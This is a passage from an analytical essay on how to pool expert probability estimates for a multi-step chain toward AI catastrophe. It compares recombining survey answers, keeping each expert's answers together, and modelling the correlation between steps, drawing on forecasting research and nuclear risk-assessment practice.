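Treating each draw as a possible world requires the spread of the panel's answers to match the uncertainty a well-informed person ought to have. He concedes that his result is about what people interested in AI believe. The sorting exercise also requires answers to different steps to be independent. The simulation draws each step's answer separately, so a low answer on containment has no bearing on the other five steps. If people who expect containment to be easy have good reasons to expect the same of alignment, settling the containment question would teach us more than the exercise suggests.

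### Changing the panel, the chain and the extremes

With only the self-described experts, the distribution was flatter and had a higher geometric mean of odds, but 35% to 40% of the draws were still under 3%. Bates got a similar share from the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers after multiplying their odds by 1.5 to bring the overall risk up to the Future Fund's. He called this adjustment ad hoc and noted that it would break any correlation Carlsmith had intended. He also ran the method on the original answers, and the results still leaned towards low risk.

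Bates also checked whether the procedure itself creates a skew, by making 20 copies of each of Carlsmith's figures, altering each copy by no more than 1%, and recombining them. The result almost exactly matched the product of the original figures. This confirms that the skew comes from the spread in people's answers, but it can't show whether independence is a safe assumption, because when answers differ so little, even perfect correlation between the steps would change the mean by no more than about a hundredth of its value.

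He then shortened the chain from six steps to four, in case some were redundant, by merging disempowerment with existential catastrophe and deployment with access to high-impact inputs. Very low results became somewhat rarer, while the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. He apparently multiplied each person's answers to the merged steps before sampling, which would keep that person's answers together for two of the fifteen pairs of steps and shuffle the rest.

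The number of steps affects a recombined mean more than this check suggests. Suppose two experts give an event 64% and 4%, which average 34%. An analyst then splits the event into two steps, and the first expert gives each step 80% while the second gives each 20%. Neither has changed their mind about the event, and multiplying each expert's own answers before averaging still gives 34%. But the recombined mean, which averages the answers for each step before multiplying, is 50% × 50%, or 25%. Anyone who recombines answers therefore needs a reason for how they split the event, since adding steps can lower the result without any new information.

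A commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers. Bates removed the top and bottom 10% of answers to each step, about four people's answers at either end, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, the largest change any check made to the headline figure. Only the containment step still had answers spread over an order of magnitude. Bates accepted this as an important limitation that he had overlooked.

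He also defended wide ranges by comparison with trials of cancer drugs, where the best estimate may be that a new drug is 50% better than its rivals while the range of plausible values still includes no improvement. He thought it would be bold to claim more precise knowledge of almost every step towards an AI catastrophe than a clinical trial provides about one drug. This is a fair reason to keep a wide range for each step, but it doesn't show that the lowest few answers in a volunteer survey are a good guide to how low the range should go. Those answers account for most of the difference between 7% and 1.6%.

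Recombining also lets a single outlier affect more of the results. Someone who gives extremely low answers to three of the six steps affects one whole-chain product in 42, or 2.4%. After recombining, about 7% of the draws contain at least one of those three answers.

### Idealised independent experts

The calculation would be right for a panel of idealised independent experts. Write the marginal distribution for step 1 as F₁(x), the share of the real panel who answer x or less, and define F₂ to F₆ in the same way for the other steps. An idealised expert gives answers p₁ to p₆ such that

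P(p₁ ≤ x₁, …, p₆ ≤ x₆) = F₁(x₁) × … × F₆(x₆)

If a quarter of the real panel say 20% or less on alignment and a third say 50% or less on containment, then exactly a twelfth of the idealised experts give both answers. In the real panel, that share could be anything from zero to a quarter.

To simulate such experts, an analyst draws one answer at random from each column, multiplies them, and repeats this several thousand times. Each draw can only return a value that someone gave, and with 42 answers to a question, the low tail may consist of two or three people's round numbers, so it can make sense to smooth each column first. The analyst can put a narrow bell curve around every answer, preferably on the scale of log odds so that nothing falls outside 0 and 1, or fit a single curve to the whole column. Candidates for the single curve include a bell curve in log odds and the beta distribution,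 a flexible family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1.

Smoothing is less innocent than it sounds. Bates tried choosing beta curves by matching the mean and variance of the answers, a technique called the method of moments, and reported that it fitted his data very badly. A column with a mean m and a variance v gets the shape parameters

α = m × (m(1 − m)/v − 1) and β = (1 − m) × (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

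Suppose the answers average 50% with a standard deviation of 35 points. Both parameters of the fitted beta curve are then 0.52, and because they are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. This is true even if most of the panel answered near 50% and a few people at the extremes produced the large variance. About 6% of draws from this curve would be below 1%, whether or not anyone on the panel gave such a figure. Replacing the answers with a smooth curve that has the same mean does not change the mean of the final products, but their geometric mean depends heavily on the low tail, which comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

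An analyst could justify using idealised experts in two ways. First, the real experts' answers to different steps may be unrelated. In that case, the product of Alice's first answer and Bob's second comes from the same distribution as the product of Alice's own two answers, so mixing does no harm. Second, the answers may be related, but only for reasons that have no bearing on the truth.

Bates relied mainly on the claim that the answers were close to unrelated, but warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In his example, AGI that copies a human brain turns out to be the easiest kind to build. Alignment might then also be easy, and an analyst couldn't draw the two answers separately. He tried a correction and concluded that the job needed a better statistician. Keeping each person's answers together gives 17.3% instead of his 9.65%, which is some reason to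 doubt that the answers are unrelated.

If the answers are related, idealised experts need a different defence, and a comment on Aida and Bjorn suggests one. Recombining their answers assumes that each of them is equally likely to be the one who is right at any step, independently of the other steps. Aida is then probably right about two, three or four of the six steps, and Bjorn about the others. This is reasonable if each of them knows some parts of the subject, but not if they disagree about a single fact that affects every step.

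### Why an analyst might recombine

The most practical advantage of recombining is that it can use answers from experts who estimated only some of the steps leading to catastrophe. Multiplying each expert's own estimates together requires an answer for every step, which excludes those experts. A virologist, for example, may have a good estimate of how easily a pathogen spreads but no opinion on how governments would react. Recombining lets the virologist answer the first question and a political scientist answer the second.

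Recombining can also use estimates from people who never considered the whole chain. Besides the eleven complete sets of estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers, Bates found about twenty published estimates of single steps, most of them in a database compiled by Michael Aird. He left most of these out of his main analysis because their questions didn't quite match his. Had they matched, only a method that combines the estimates for each step separately could have used them. The Drake equation has the same advantage, because an astronomer can estimate the number of planets without having a view on the origin of life.

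The other strong reason to recombine is that keeping each expert's answers together lets mood compound across steps. Suppose the right answer to each of six steps is 50%, so the right final figure is 1.6%. Half of a panel is gloomy and doubles the odds at every step, answering 66.7% each time. The other half is cheerful and halves the odds, answering 33.3%. Their products are 8.8% and 0.14%, which average 4.5%, almost three times too high, even though nobody's mood contains any evidence. Recombining gives an average of 50% at each step and a mean final figure of 1.6%.

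The example works because the moods are symmetrical and unrelated to the facts. If the gloomy half had instead seen evidence that all six steps are likely, the cheerful half had seen evidence that all six are unlikely, and each half was equally likely to be right, then 4.5% would be the correct figure and shuffling would replace it with a wrong one. Recombining can remove differences in mood from the pairings, but it leaves the column averages unchanged, so it can't correct averages that are too high. If the entire panel is gloomy, every column averages 66.7%, and the recombined mean is 8.8%, the same figure that anyone on the panel would have given.

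Recombining has a more modest use when answers to different steps are unrelated. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 42 estimates, which show only roughly how often an estimate would exceed 50%, since one respondent more or less changes the share by 2.4 points. Combining answers from different respondents fills in the gaps between those estimates, much as Sandberg and colleagues combined answers from different sources to explore values of N that no author had published.

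### What more draws cannot add

An analyst who wants the arithmetic mean can multiply the column means instead of drawing samples. Answers drawn separately from each column have no covariance, so the mean of their products converges to the product of the column means as the number of draws grows. This holds even if some people skip questions and the columns have different lengths.

In the 2022 survey, the product of the column means is 9.74%, and the mean of the 5,000 draws is 9.65%. The 0.09-point difference is no larger than chance would produce. The shares of draws below 3% and above 50% imply that the draws have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, so their mean has a standard error of at least 0.14 points.

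Sampling is useful only for the shape of the distribution, such as the median or the share of draws under 3%. Sandberg and colleagues needed the shape because they wanted the probability that N is below 1, which can't be calculated from the average of N. For an AI catastrophe, each product is already a probability. If one of the draws were correct and each were equally likely to be the correct one, the probability of catastrophe would be their mean, 9.7%.

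Bates presents his main result as a fall from 18.7% without uncertainty to 1.6% with it. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, but for the first he pooled each column before multiplying, and for the second he multiplied first and then pooled the products. Within a column, an answer of 99.9% exactly offsets one of 0.1%, because their odds are 999:1 and 1:999. When the two are multiplied together, they don't offset each other, since 99.9% of 0.1% is still about 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean, pooling before or after multiplying gives the same result, 9.74%. So most of the fall comes from the averaging rule, whose merits are disputed, rather than from letting the answers vary.

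The number of possible mixtures can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all reuse the same answers. If 42 people each answer a question on all six steps, their 252 answers form 42⁶ combinations, about 5.5 billion. About 69% of these mix six different people, and only one in 131 million takes all six answers from the same person.

Suppose the standard deviation of the answers to each step is 40% of their average. With 42 respondents, each average has a standard error of about 6% of its value. If answers to different steps are unrelated, the product of the six averages has a standard error of about 15%, or 1.5 percentage points on a mean of 9.7%. A correlation of 0.2 between steps would increase that to about 2.1 points, because a panel that happens to contain too many pessimists will have averages that are too high for all six steps. Going through all 5.5 billion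 combinations would not reduce either error. To estimate the margin of error, an analyst should redraw the 42 respondents, keeping each person's answers together, and repeat the whole calculation for every new panel.

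## The case for keeping each expert's answers together

Recombining treats a panel's answers as separate information about separate questions. People who prefer to keep each expert's answers together think those answers form a unit, because an expert's probabilities for the different steps usually come from one view of how the world works.

### Experts as rival models

Suppose one AI researcher expects capabilities to jump suddenly. Developers would then have little time to test whether their systems were aligned, and nobody would have much practice at stopping one that misbehaved, so this researcher considers both misalignment and a failure of containment likely. A colleague expects slow progress, with plenty of small accidents to learn from, and considers both unlikely. Pairing the first researcher's answer on alignment with the second's on containment describes a world where AI improves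 too fast for anyone to test it but slowly enough for people to learn to contain it. That world is possible, but neither researcher thinks it likely, and recombining their answers gives mixed pairs like this one half the total weight.

The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn made this argument against Bates. Aida says 10% at all six steps and Bjorn says 99%. The commenter thought six separate disagreements were unlikely to all run in the same direction, whereas a single disagreement about something more basic would explain all six gaps. The commenter also believed that real alignment researchers differ in this way.

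Keeping rows together also helps when experts interpret the questions differently. Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 8%. The first counts any serious accident as "a lot of damage", and so gives the damage step 80% and the step from damage to catastrophe 10%. The second counts only a near-collapse of society, and so gives the same steps 10% and 80%. Recombining their answers multiplies the column averages, 45% and 45%, which gives a mean of about 20%, more than double the 8% both experts gave. The covariance here is negative, so recombining raises the estimate instead of lowering it.

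### Weights that change along the chain

The formal argument starts from an analyst who thinks that one of the experts has the right model but doesn't know which. Give expert i a starting weight wᵢ, the analyst's probability that this expert is the one who is right, with all the weights adding to 1. The expert's answers to the first two steps are pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂. Adding over the experts gives

P(step 1) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ₁

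P(steps 1 and 2) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ₁ pᵢ₂

Dividing the second line by the first gives the analyst's probability for step 2 once step 1 has happened:

P(step 2 | step 1) = Σ wᵢ′ pᵢ₂, where wᵢ′ = wᵢ pᵢ₁ / Σ wⱼ pⱼ₁

The analyst still averages the experts' answers to step 2, but first raises or lowers each expert's weight according to the probability that expert gave step 1. This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and treats the fact that step 1 happened as evidence about which expert is right.

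Aida and Bjorn start with a weight of 50% each. Aida gave step 1 a probability of 10% and Bjorn gave it 99%, so if it happens, Bjorn's weight rises to 0.99/1.09, or about 91%. The analyst repeats the calculation at each step.

| Step | Bjorn's weight before the step | Pooled probability of the step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 48.6% |
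| 4 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 47.6% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 47.1% |

For any panel, an analyst can pool forecasts one step at a time and get the same answer as multiplying each expert's six probabilities together and then averaging the products, provided the weights change at each step. Each expert's starting weight wᵢ is multiplied by the probabilities that expert gave for the earlier steps, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Each pooled probability after the first is then a fraction whose denominator is the numerator of the one before, so multiplying all six leaves only Σ wᵢ pᵢ₁pᵢ₂…pᵢ₆, where pᵢₖ is expert i's probability for step k. With two equally weighted experts, this is the mean of their two products.

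Recombining resets the weights to 50% before every step. In effect, the analyst supposes that five steps have happened, each of which Aida thought had only a 10% chance, and still trusts Aida as much as Bjorn about the sixth. The reset again leaves out the covariance. The pooled probability for step 2 (90.8%) exceeds the column average (54.5%) by Cov(p₁, p₂)/E[p₁], which is 36 points here.

The derivation holds only if one expert is right at every step. If Aida and Bjorn each know some parts of the subject, as in the defence of recombining, the weights should change less or not at all.

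Changing weights also make the result depend on fewer people. Suppose 4 members of a panel of 42 say 95% at each of six steps and the other 38 say 50%. By the sixth step, the four have 72% of the weight. If one of them had said 50% throughout, the mean of the products would fall by a fifth, from 8.4% to 6.7%, while the recombined mean would fall by only about a ninth, from 2.6% to 2.3%. An analyst who keeps each expert's answers together needs to know who the most pessimistic respondents are and whether the panel has a fair share of them.

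### Independence that every expert accepts

Averaging whole rows can, oddly, link events that every expert considers independent. Philosophers debated this effect long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose two experts estimate whether two flights from different airports will leave on time, and both consider the flights independent. The first gives each flight 90%, so the probability that both leave on time is 81%. The second gives each 30%, so the probability for both is 9%. The averages are 60% for each flight and 45% for the pair, but if the flights were independent, the pair would get 36%. Under the pooled figures, learning that the first flight left on time raises the second flight's chance from 60% to 75%, even though both experts think the flights are unconnected.

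Laddaga objected to averaging on these grounds in 1977, arguing that we usually know in advance, from theory, which events are independent. Wagner (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that people have often recommended that a group's pooled probabilities preserve any independence found in all its members' probabilities.

In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied to Laddaga that this requires giving up too much. They consider a group that assigns probabilities to at least three possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and begin with two requirements. The group must assign zero to a possibility if every member does, and its probability for each possibility may depend only on the members' probabilities for that possibility. Only weighted arithmetic means with the same weights for every possibility meet both requirements.

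They then add the requirement that the group preserve any independence its members agree on, and show that one member must have all the weight. A single awkward case is enough to prove it. Suppose one member gives two events probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and all the others give them 2/3 and 1/3. Every member regards the events as independent, so every member gives the pair 2/9, and so does any weighted average. If the first member's weight is w, the group's probabilities for the separate events are 2/3 − w/3 and 1/3 + w/3. For the group to regard them as independent,

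(2/3 − w/3) × (1/3 + w/3) = 2/9

Multiplying both sides by 9 and expanding leaves w − w² = 0, so w is either 0 or 1. The same argument applies to each member's weight. Since the weights add to 1, one member has weight 1 and the others have 0, so the group's pooled opinion is that member's opinion.

Lehrer and Wagner would rather give up the independence requirement. In a horse race, someone's probabilities might happen to make "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins", but this would be an unimportant coincidence, and the group has no reason to preserve it. They concede in a note that independence can matter when people consider repeated trials, and that averaging can then give puzzling results.

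The flights are closer to repeated trials than to a horse race, so the concession matters here. But the result isn't very puzzling if we take the average to express uncertainty about which expert is right. A punctual first flight is then evidence that the optimist understands airlines better, though it would be poor evidence if the optimist had good information about one airport and only a hunch about the other.

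A pooling rule can also preserve the independence the experts agree on without letting one expert determine the result. The analyst lists the four possible outcomes for the two flights, takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each, and rescales the means to total 100%. This gives each flight a 66.3% chance and the pair a 43.9% chance, which is the single-flight chance squared, as independence requires.

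This rule breaks the second of Lehrer and Wagner's original requirements. If the analyst lists only two outcomes, "both on time" and "not both on time", the rule gives "both on time" a probability of 39.4%. The estimate therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the alternatives, even though neither expert's beliefs have changed. The arithmetic mean is 45% however the analyst divides them.

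### Pooling premises or conclusions

A similar problem arises in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if a contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade. One judge accepts both premises, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. Two of the three judges accept each premise, but only one accepts the conclusion. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the premises and not liable if it votes on the conclusion.

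The conflict remains when the judges give probabilities. If "accept" means 90% and "reject" means 10%, each premise averages 63.3%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 40.1% probability of liability. If each judge treats the premises as independent, the judges' own probabilities of liability are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. Recombining experts' answers pools premises, as in the first calculation, while averaging each expert's product for the whole chain pools conclusions, as in the second.

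Voting on premises can be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, and errors are independent. When the defendant is liable, a vote on the premises reaches that verdict 61% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion only 49%, because a judge who is wrong about either premise votes the wrong way on the conclusion. But when both premises are false, the premise vote wrongly finds the defendant liable more often, 4.7% of the time against 2.3% for the conclusion vote.

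But if each judge is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always reach the same verdict. The gain from voting on premises came entirely from assuming that a judge's mistakes on the two questions are unrelated. That assumption fails when panel members disagree because of one underlying question.

Pooling conditional premises has another weakness, because the answer can depend on which question comes first. The two invented experts below have consistent beliefs about events A and B.

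| Probability | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| B, given A | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| A, given B | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Both A and B | 40% | 10% | 25% |

An analyst who asks about A first and then about B given A multiplies the average answers, 45% and 75%, and gets 33.8%. Starting with B gives 30% × 75%, or 22.5%. The order doesn't change any individual expert's joint probability, so averaging the joint probabilities gives 25% either way. Some chains have a natural order in time, but others don't. For example, Carlsmith could have asked about the difficulty of building safe systems before asking about incentives.

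### The case against the geometric mean

The argument so far assumes the arithmetic mean. Bates's headline estimate used the geometric mean of odds, which rises only from 1.6% to 2.3% when each respondent's answers stay together, and missing answers may account for part of that change. Anyone who wants to keep each respondent's answers together because they are correlated therefore also needs to argue for the arithmetic mean.

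Commenters on the essay offered counterexamples using coins. In one, someone flips a fair coin to choose which of two biased coins to toss next. The first lands heads 99% of the time and the second 1%. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. This refutes only the geometric mean of probabilities, since the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, gives 50%.

The geometric mean of odds does fail in a revised version of the example. A player tosses two coins and wins only if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to be a bad coin, which lands heads 2% of the time, or a good coin, which lands heads 98% of the time. The chance of winning is 1% with the bad coin and 49% with the good one, so the overall chance is the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, a player who believes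 the 9% figure will turn down a bet worth $5 on average.

Another commenter applied the same reasoning to Bates's own results. In his simulation, 7.6% of the draws had a risk above 35%. If the draws are worlds we might live in, as he proposed, those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe. That is already more than his headline figure of 1.6%, so on his own interpretation of the draws, the headline figure is too low to be a betting probability.

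### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Forecasters who recommend the geometric mean of odds as a default see its sensitivity to extreme answers as an advantage. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Bates defended the low figure for Aida and Bjorn in the same way, noting that the arithmetic mean would barely change if Aida's total were 1% rather than one in a million. This insensitivity is a flaw if Aida's confidence reflects knowledge. But if she is just as likely as Bjorn to have the wrong model, exactly how small her number is shouldn't matter much.

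They also cite a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling method has this property if, whenever the experts agree on how strongly new evidence bears on an event, the analyst gets the same result by pooling their probabilities before or after the update. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 50% and 10%, then learn of evidence that has a 90% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 10% chance if it won't. Their probabilities rise to 90% and 50%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 75% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 70% if the experts update first and 79.4% if the analyst averages first.

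The discrepancy disappears if the weights can change. The first expert's beliefs implied a 50% chance of finding the clue and the second's implied 18%, so finding it is evidence for the first expert, whose weight should rise from 50% to 73.5%. With that weight, the average of 90% and 50% is 79.4%, the same as before. External Bayesianity is therefore an objection to an arithmetic mean with fixed weights, but not to the changing weights that come from multiplying along each row.

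The empirical evidence is more of a problem for the arithmetic mean. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. An extremised version, which pushes the pooled forecast further from 50%, did better still. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later scored the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives the Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome), where lower is better.

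| Pooling rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds performs better in both columns, but the choice of weights matters more than the choice of rule. Specialists in structured expert judgement, who test experts on questions with known answers, likewise find that weighting experts by their scores works better than weighting them equally. On a more recent set of 330 Metaculus questions, the gap between the two means with recency weights was 0.004 instead of 0.006.

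A rule can also score well because it happens to offset a bias in the forecasts. The plain geometric mean of probabilities came first among the simple rules in the original Metaculus test because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the probability of "yes", and this rule pulls estimates towards zero. The advantage disappeared in a later rerun.

These tests are good evidence about pooling forecasts of single events, but none of them involved pooling estimates for a chain of conditional steps. No one can score a forecast of human extinction, and even for events that can be scored, Brier scores barely distinguish between low probabilities. Someone who says 1.6% when the right figure is 9.7% scores less than 0.007 points worse on average.

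### Models and considered opinions

The forum's main defender of the geometric mean of odds says the arithmetic mean is correct for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, an exception that covers much of the case for keeping each expert's answers together. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that transformative AI arrives by a given date if it comes from today's kind of language model, and again if it comes from emulating a brain. The overall probability is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely each route is. The geometric mean of odds is for considered opinions from people who have already weighed the rival models and one another's arguments. The two-expert problem in *Average probabilities, not log odds* falls under the exception because it concerns someone who has no idea which expert to trust.

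Survey respondents could be either. Suppose Aida and Bjorn each allow a 5% chance that the other's whole model is right. Aida's probability of catastrophe rises from one in a million to 4.7%, Bjorn's falls from 94.1% to 89.4%, and their arithmetic mean is still 47.1%. But the geometric mean of odds rises from 0.4% to 39%. Even a 1% allowance would raise it to 27%. The 0.4% figure therefore requires two people who are almost certain of opposite models, and in that situation the rule's defender would use the arithmetic mean.

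If Aida is hedging, her answers should also change from step to step. She should say about 14%, 40% and 85% on the first three steps, because each step that happens should make her think Bjorn's model is more likely. Repeating 10% at every step is a sign that she either has no doubts or hasn't really imagined the earlier steps happening.

Critics of the geometric mean also object that the best way to pool forecasts depends on how the probability will be used. Suppose someone must choose between a guaranteed prize worth 10 and a chance p of a prize worth 500, and two experts say that p is 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean, which makes it the better choice, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert's figure drops to one in a billion, the gamble is worth less than 10 using the geometric mean, even for a prize of 500,000. Using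 the arithmetic mean, it would still be worth about 25,000 because of the first expert's 10%.

The arithmetic mean fails in a different example. One expert gives an institution a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and another gives it a 0.1% chance. Averaging the rates gives 5.05%, and an expected life of about 20 years. The geometric mean gives about 100 years. But the first expert's rate implies an expected life of 10 years and the second's implies 1,000, so if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected life is 505 years, which neither mean of the annual rates gives.

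The institution's survival is a chain of steps, one for each year, and the experts' weights have to change with each step. After 20 years without a collapse, the second expert's weight has risen from 50% to 89%, and the pooled annual risk has fallen from 5% to 1.2%. An analyst who fixes the annual risk at any average on day one misses this change. Calculating the final quantity separately from each expert's estimates, and then averaging the results, gives the right answer in both examples. Keeping each expert's answers together applies the same method to a catastrophe.

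Averaging forecasts can fail when experts have different information. For example, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two, who can see only their own cards, are asked for the probability that the third has the king. If both say 50%, neither of them has it, so the third player must. The correct probability is 100%, but any average of the two answers is 50%.

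### Whether to average at all

Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and replied more generally that any average is a poor guide when the distribution is lopsided. He pointed out that people have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but a shop that stocked trousers with 1.97 legs would sell none. He also imagined a house with an estimated 10% risk of fire each year. If a careless electrician wired it, the true risk is 50% and the owner should sell or rewire. Otherwise it is 1% and the owner can relax. The owner should first find out who did the wiring, because no sensible plan suits a 10% risk.

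This is a good argument for investigating, but an owner who must insure the house before finding out still needs the 10% estimate. Funders are often in the same position because they have to commit money before anyone knows how hard alignment is.

A distribution's usefulness also depends on the facts that distinguish one possible world from another. One of the essay's critics noted that a 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% with 0.1% otherwise. These cases suggest very different plans, but someone asked for a single probability would answer 10% in each. An analyst can't tell from the spread of a panel's answers which case each respondent has in mind. If each expert's answers are kept together, the analyst can at least ask Aida and Bjorn what they disagree about. A recombined draw usually mixes several people's answers,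 so there may be nobody who holds the resulting view and could explain it.

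## The case for modelling the correlation

Recombining a panel's answers sets the correlation between steps to zero, while keeping each expert's answers together leaves in whatever correlation those answers happen to have. An analyst who finds both choices too extreme can treat the correlation as another uncertain quantity and estimate it. Nuclear engineers have long done this, because they also multiply uncertain probabilities to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened.

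### Two pumps with one uncertain failure probability

Imagine a reactor with two cooling pumps of the same design. Either pump is enough, so cooling fails only if both do. Engineers don't know the exact probability q that a pump of this design fails when needed, so they estimate it from the records of many similar pumps and use the same estimate for both. Assume that neither pump's failure causes the other's. For any particular value of q, the probability that both fail is q², and the engineers' overall probability is the average of q² over the values they consider possible. By the definition of variance,

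E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

Squaring the average estimate gives too low an answer because it leaves out the variance. This is the covariance identity again, except that the two columns are identical. Apostolakis and Kaplan explained the mistake in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). The cause is state-of-knowledge correlation. The pumps don't affect each other, but if the estimate for one is too low, so is the estimate for the other.

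The error can be large. Engineers often describe q with a lognormal distribution, and Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, uses the fact that any power of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal. Applying the earlier formula for a lognormal average to both q and q², with σ² for the variance of ln q, gives

E[q²] / E[q]² = exp(σ²)

If the 95th percentile of q is ten times its median, then 1.645σ = ln 10, so σ is about 1.4 and the ratio is about 7. With three pumps, the exponent triples and the ratio is about 360, but this holds only if q is so small that the curve puts almost no probability on values above 1, which are impossible.

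Updating would again avoid the error. An engineer who has just seen the first pump fail should raise the estimated probability that the second will fail to E[q²]/E[q], seven times the original figure. A program that multiplies the average by itself doesn't make this update.

### What the nuclear guidance requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers the problem in its 2009 *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments). The commission revised the document in 2017 and still listed that revision as the latest in August 2026.

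The revision gives an example with two valves, using data from Apostolakis and Kaplan. Each valve has an average failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 2.3 in a million chance that both valves fail, but the correct average is 6.0 in a million, which is 2.7 times higher. The correct variance is about 50 times higher, so an analyst who ignores the correlation is also far too confident.

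To correct this, the NRC tells analysts to group components whose failure rates come from the same data. In each run of a simulation, the analyst draws one value per group and uses it for every component in the group. An analyst applying the same method to a panel of experts would draw one expert per run and use that person's answers to all six steps.

Ignoring the correlation can also remove accidents from the model. A plant model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those below a cut-off frequency, such as one in a billion per year. A combination can fall below the cut-off when the analyst assumes independence but above it when the analyst includes the shared uncertainty. Someone who drops a route to an AI catastrophe because its recombined probability looks negligible risks the same mistake.

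The NRC prefers analysts to include the correlation from the start, since testing whether it matters can take as much work. Anyone who leaves it out must justify treating it as negligible. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, offers some fallbacks for older models in its companion guidance. For example, an analyst can check whether the combinations that determine the result contain any correlated components.

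The NRC also distinguishes this correlation from common-cause failure, such as a flood that disables both pumps. Common-cause failure is a correlation between events, and modelling it doesn't account for shared uncertainty about failure rates, so a plant model needs to include both.

Accounting for correlation sometimes barely changes the estimate. Choi calculated the effect for a model of a whole plant with 24,083 combinations of failures, of which 3,641 included correlated components. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage rose by less than 1%, from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years. When Choi ran 100 simulations of 100,000 draws each, their averages varied by more than that through chance alone, from 1.071 to 1.142. A plant's total is the sum of thousands of combinations, so correlation within a minority of them can make little difference. A six-step chain, by contrast, is a single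 combination, and any of its steps may be correlated with the others.

Earthquakes provide a closer comparison, because the correlation between components is rarely zero or one. In *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) describe how analysts usually assume one of these extremes. Analysts assume that if one of several identical components side by side fails, all of them fail, which sometimes overstates the risk. They treat different components, or similar ones in different parts of a plant, as fully independent, which sometimes understates it. After reviewing several alternatives, Budnitz and colleagues recommend separating the variation that components share from the variation that affects each component alone.

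Expert panels need a similar compromise. Two identical pumps share one failure probability, but the difficulty of aligning an AI and the difficulty of containing it are separate quantities, even if an expert's views on one influence their views on the other. Nuclear practice is therefore a good reason to include a correlation between steps, but we can't take the size of that correlation from it.

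### Keeping people whole some of the time

The simplest model for a panel is a mixture. For each draw, the analyst keeps one expert's answers together with probability w, and otherwise picks a new expert at every step. The mean of the draws is

w × (mean whole-chain product) + (1 − w) × (mean recombined estimate)

For the 2022 survey, w = 0.5 gives half of 17.3% plus half of 9.7%, or 13.5%. Each increase of 0.1 in w adds about 0.8 percentage points. Any problem with the two means, such as missing answers, also affects the result.

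One interpretation of w is the analyst's probability that each expert's answers form a unit, as they would if one expert had the right model of the whole problem. The remaining probability goes to the idealised independent experts. A second interpretation, which requires no assumption about who is right, is that w scales the correlations between steps. Mixing leaves the answers to each step unchanged and multiplies the covariance between any two steps by w, so w = 0.5 halves every correlation in the panel.

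The mixture involves one decision for the whole chain, but an analyst could instead decide before every step whether to stay with the current expert or pick again at random. For Aida and Bjorn, the mixture gives 24.8% when w is 0.5. A 50% chance of staying with the current expert at each step gives 12.6%, because a draw rarely keeps the same expert for the whole chain. Deciding at each step suits a chain in which neighbouring steps have more in common than distant ones, such as one that begins with engineering and ends with politics.

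### A shared optimism factor

A latent-factor model explains the correlation with something the survey didn't measure directly, such as each expert's general pessimism. If pᵢₖ is expert i's answer to step k, the model is

ln(pᵢₖ / (1 − pᵢₖ)) = aₖ + bₖzᵢ + eᵢₖ

The left side is the log odds of the answer. On the right, aₖ is the typical log odds for the step, zᵢ is the expert's pessimism on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, bₖ is how strongly pessimism affects that step, and eᵢₖ covers everything specific to one expert and one step. If b is the same at every step and eᵢₖ has standard deviation s, the correlation between the log odds of any two steps is b²/(b² + s²). The steps are independent when b is zero, and pessimism explains all the disagreement when s is zero.

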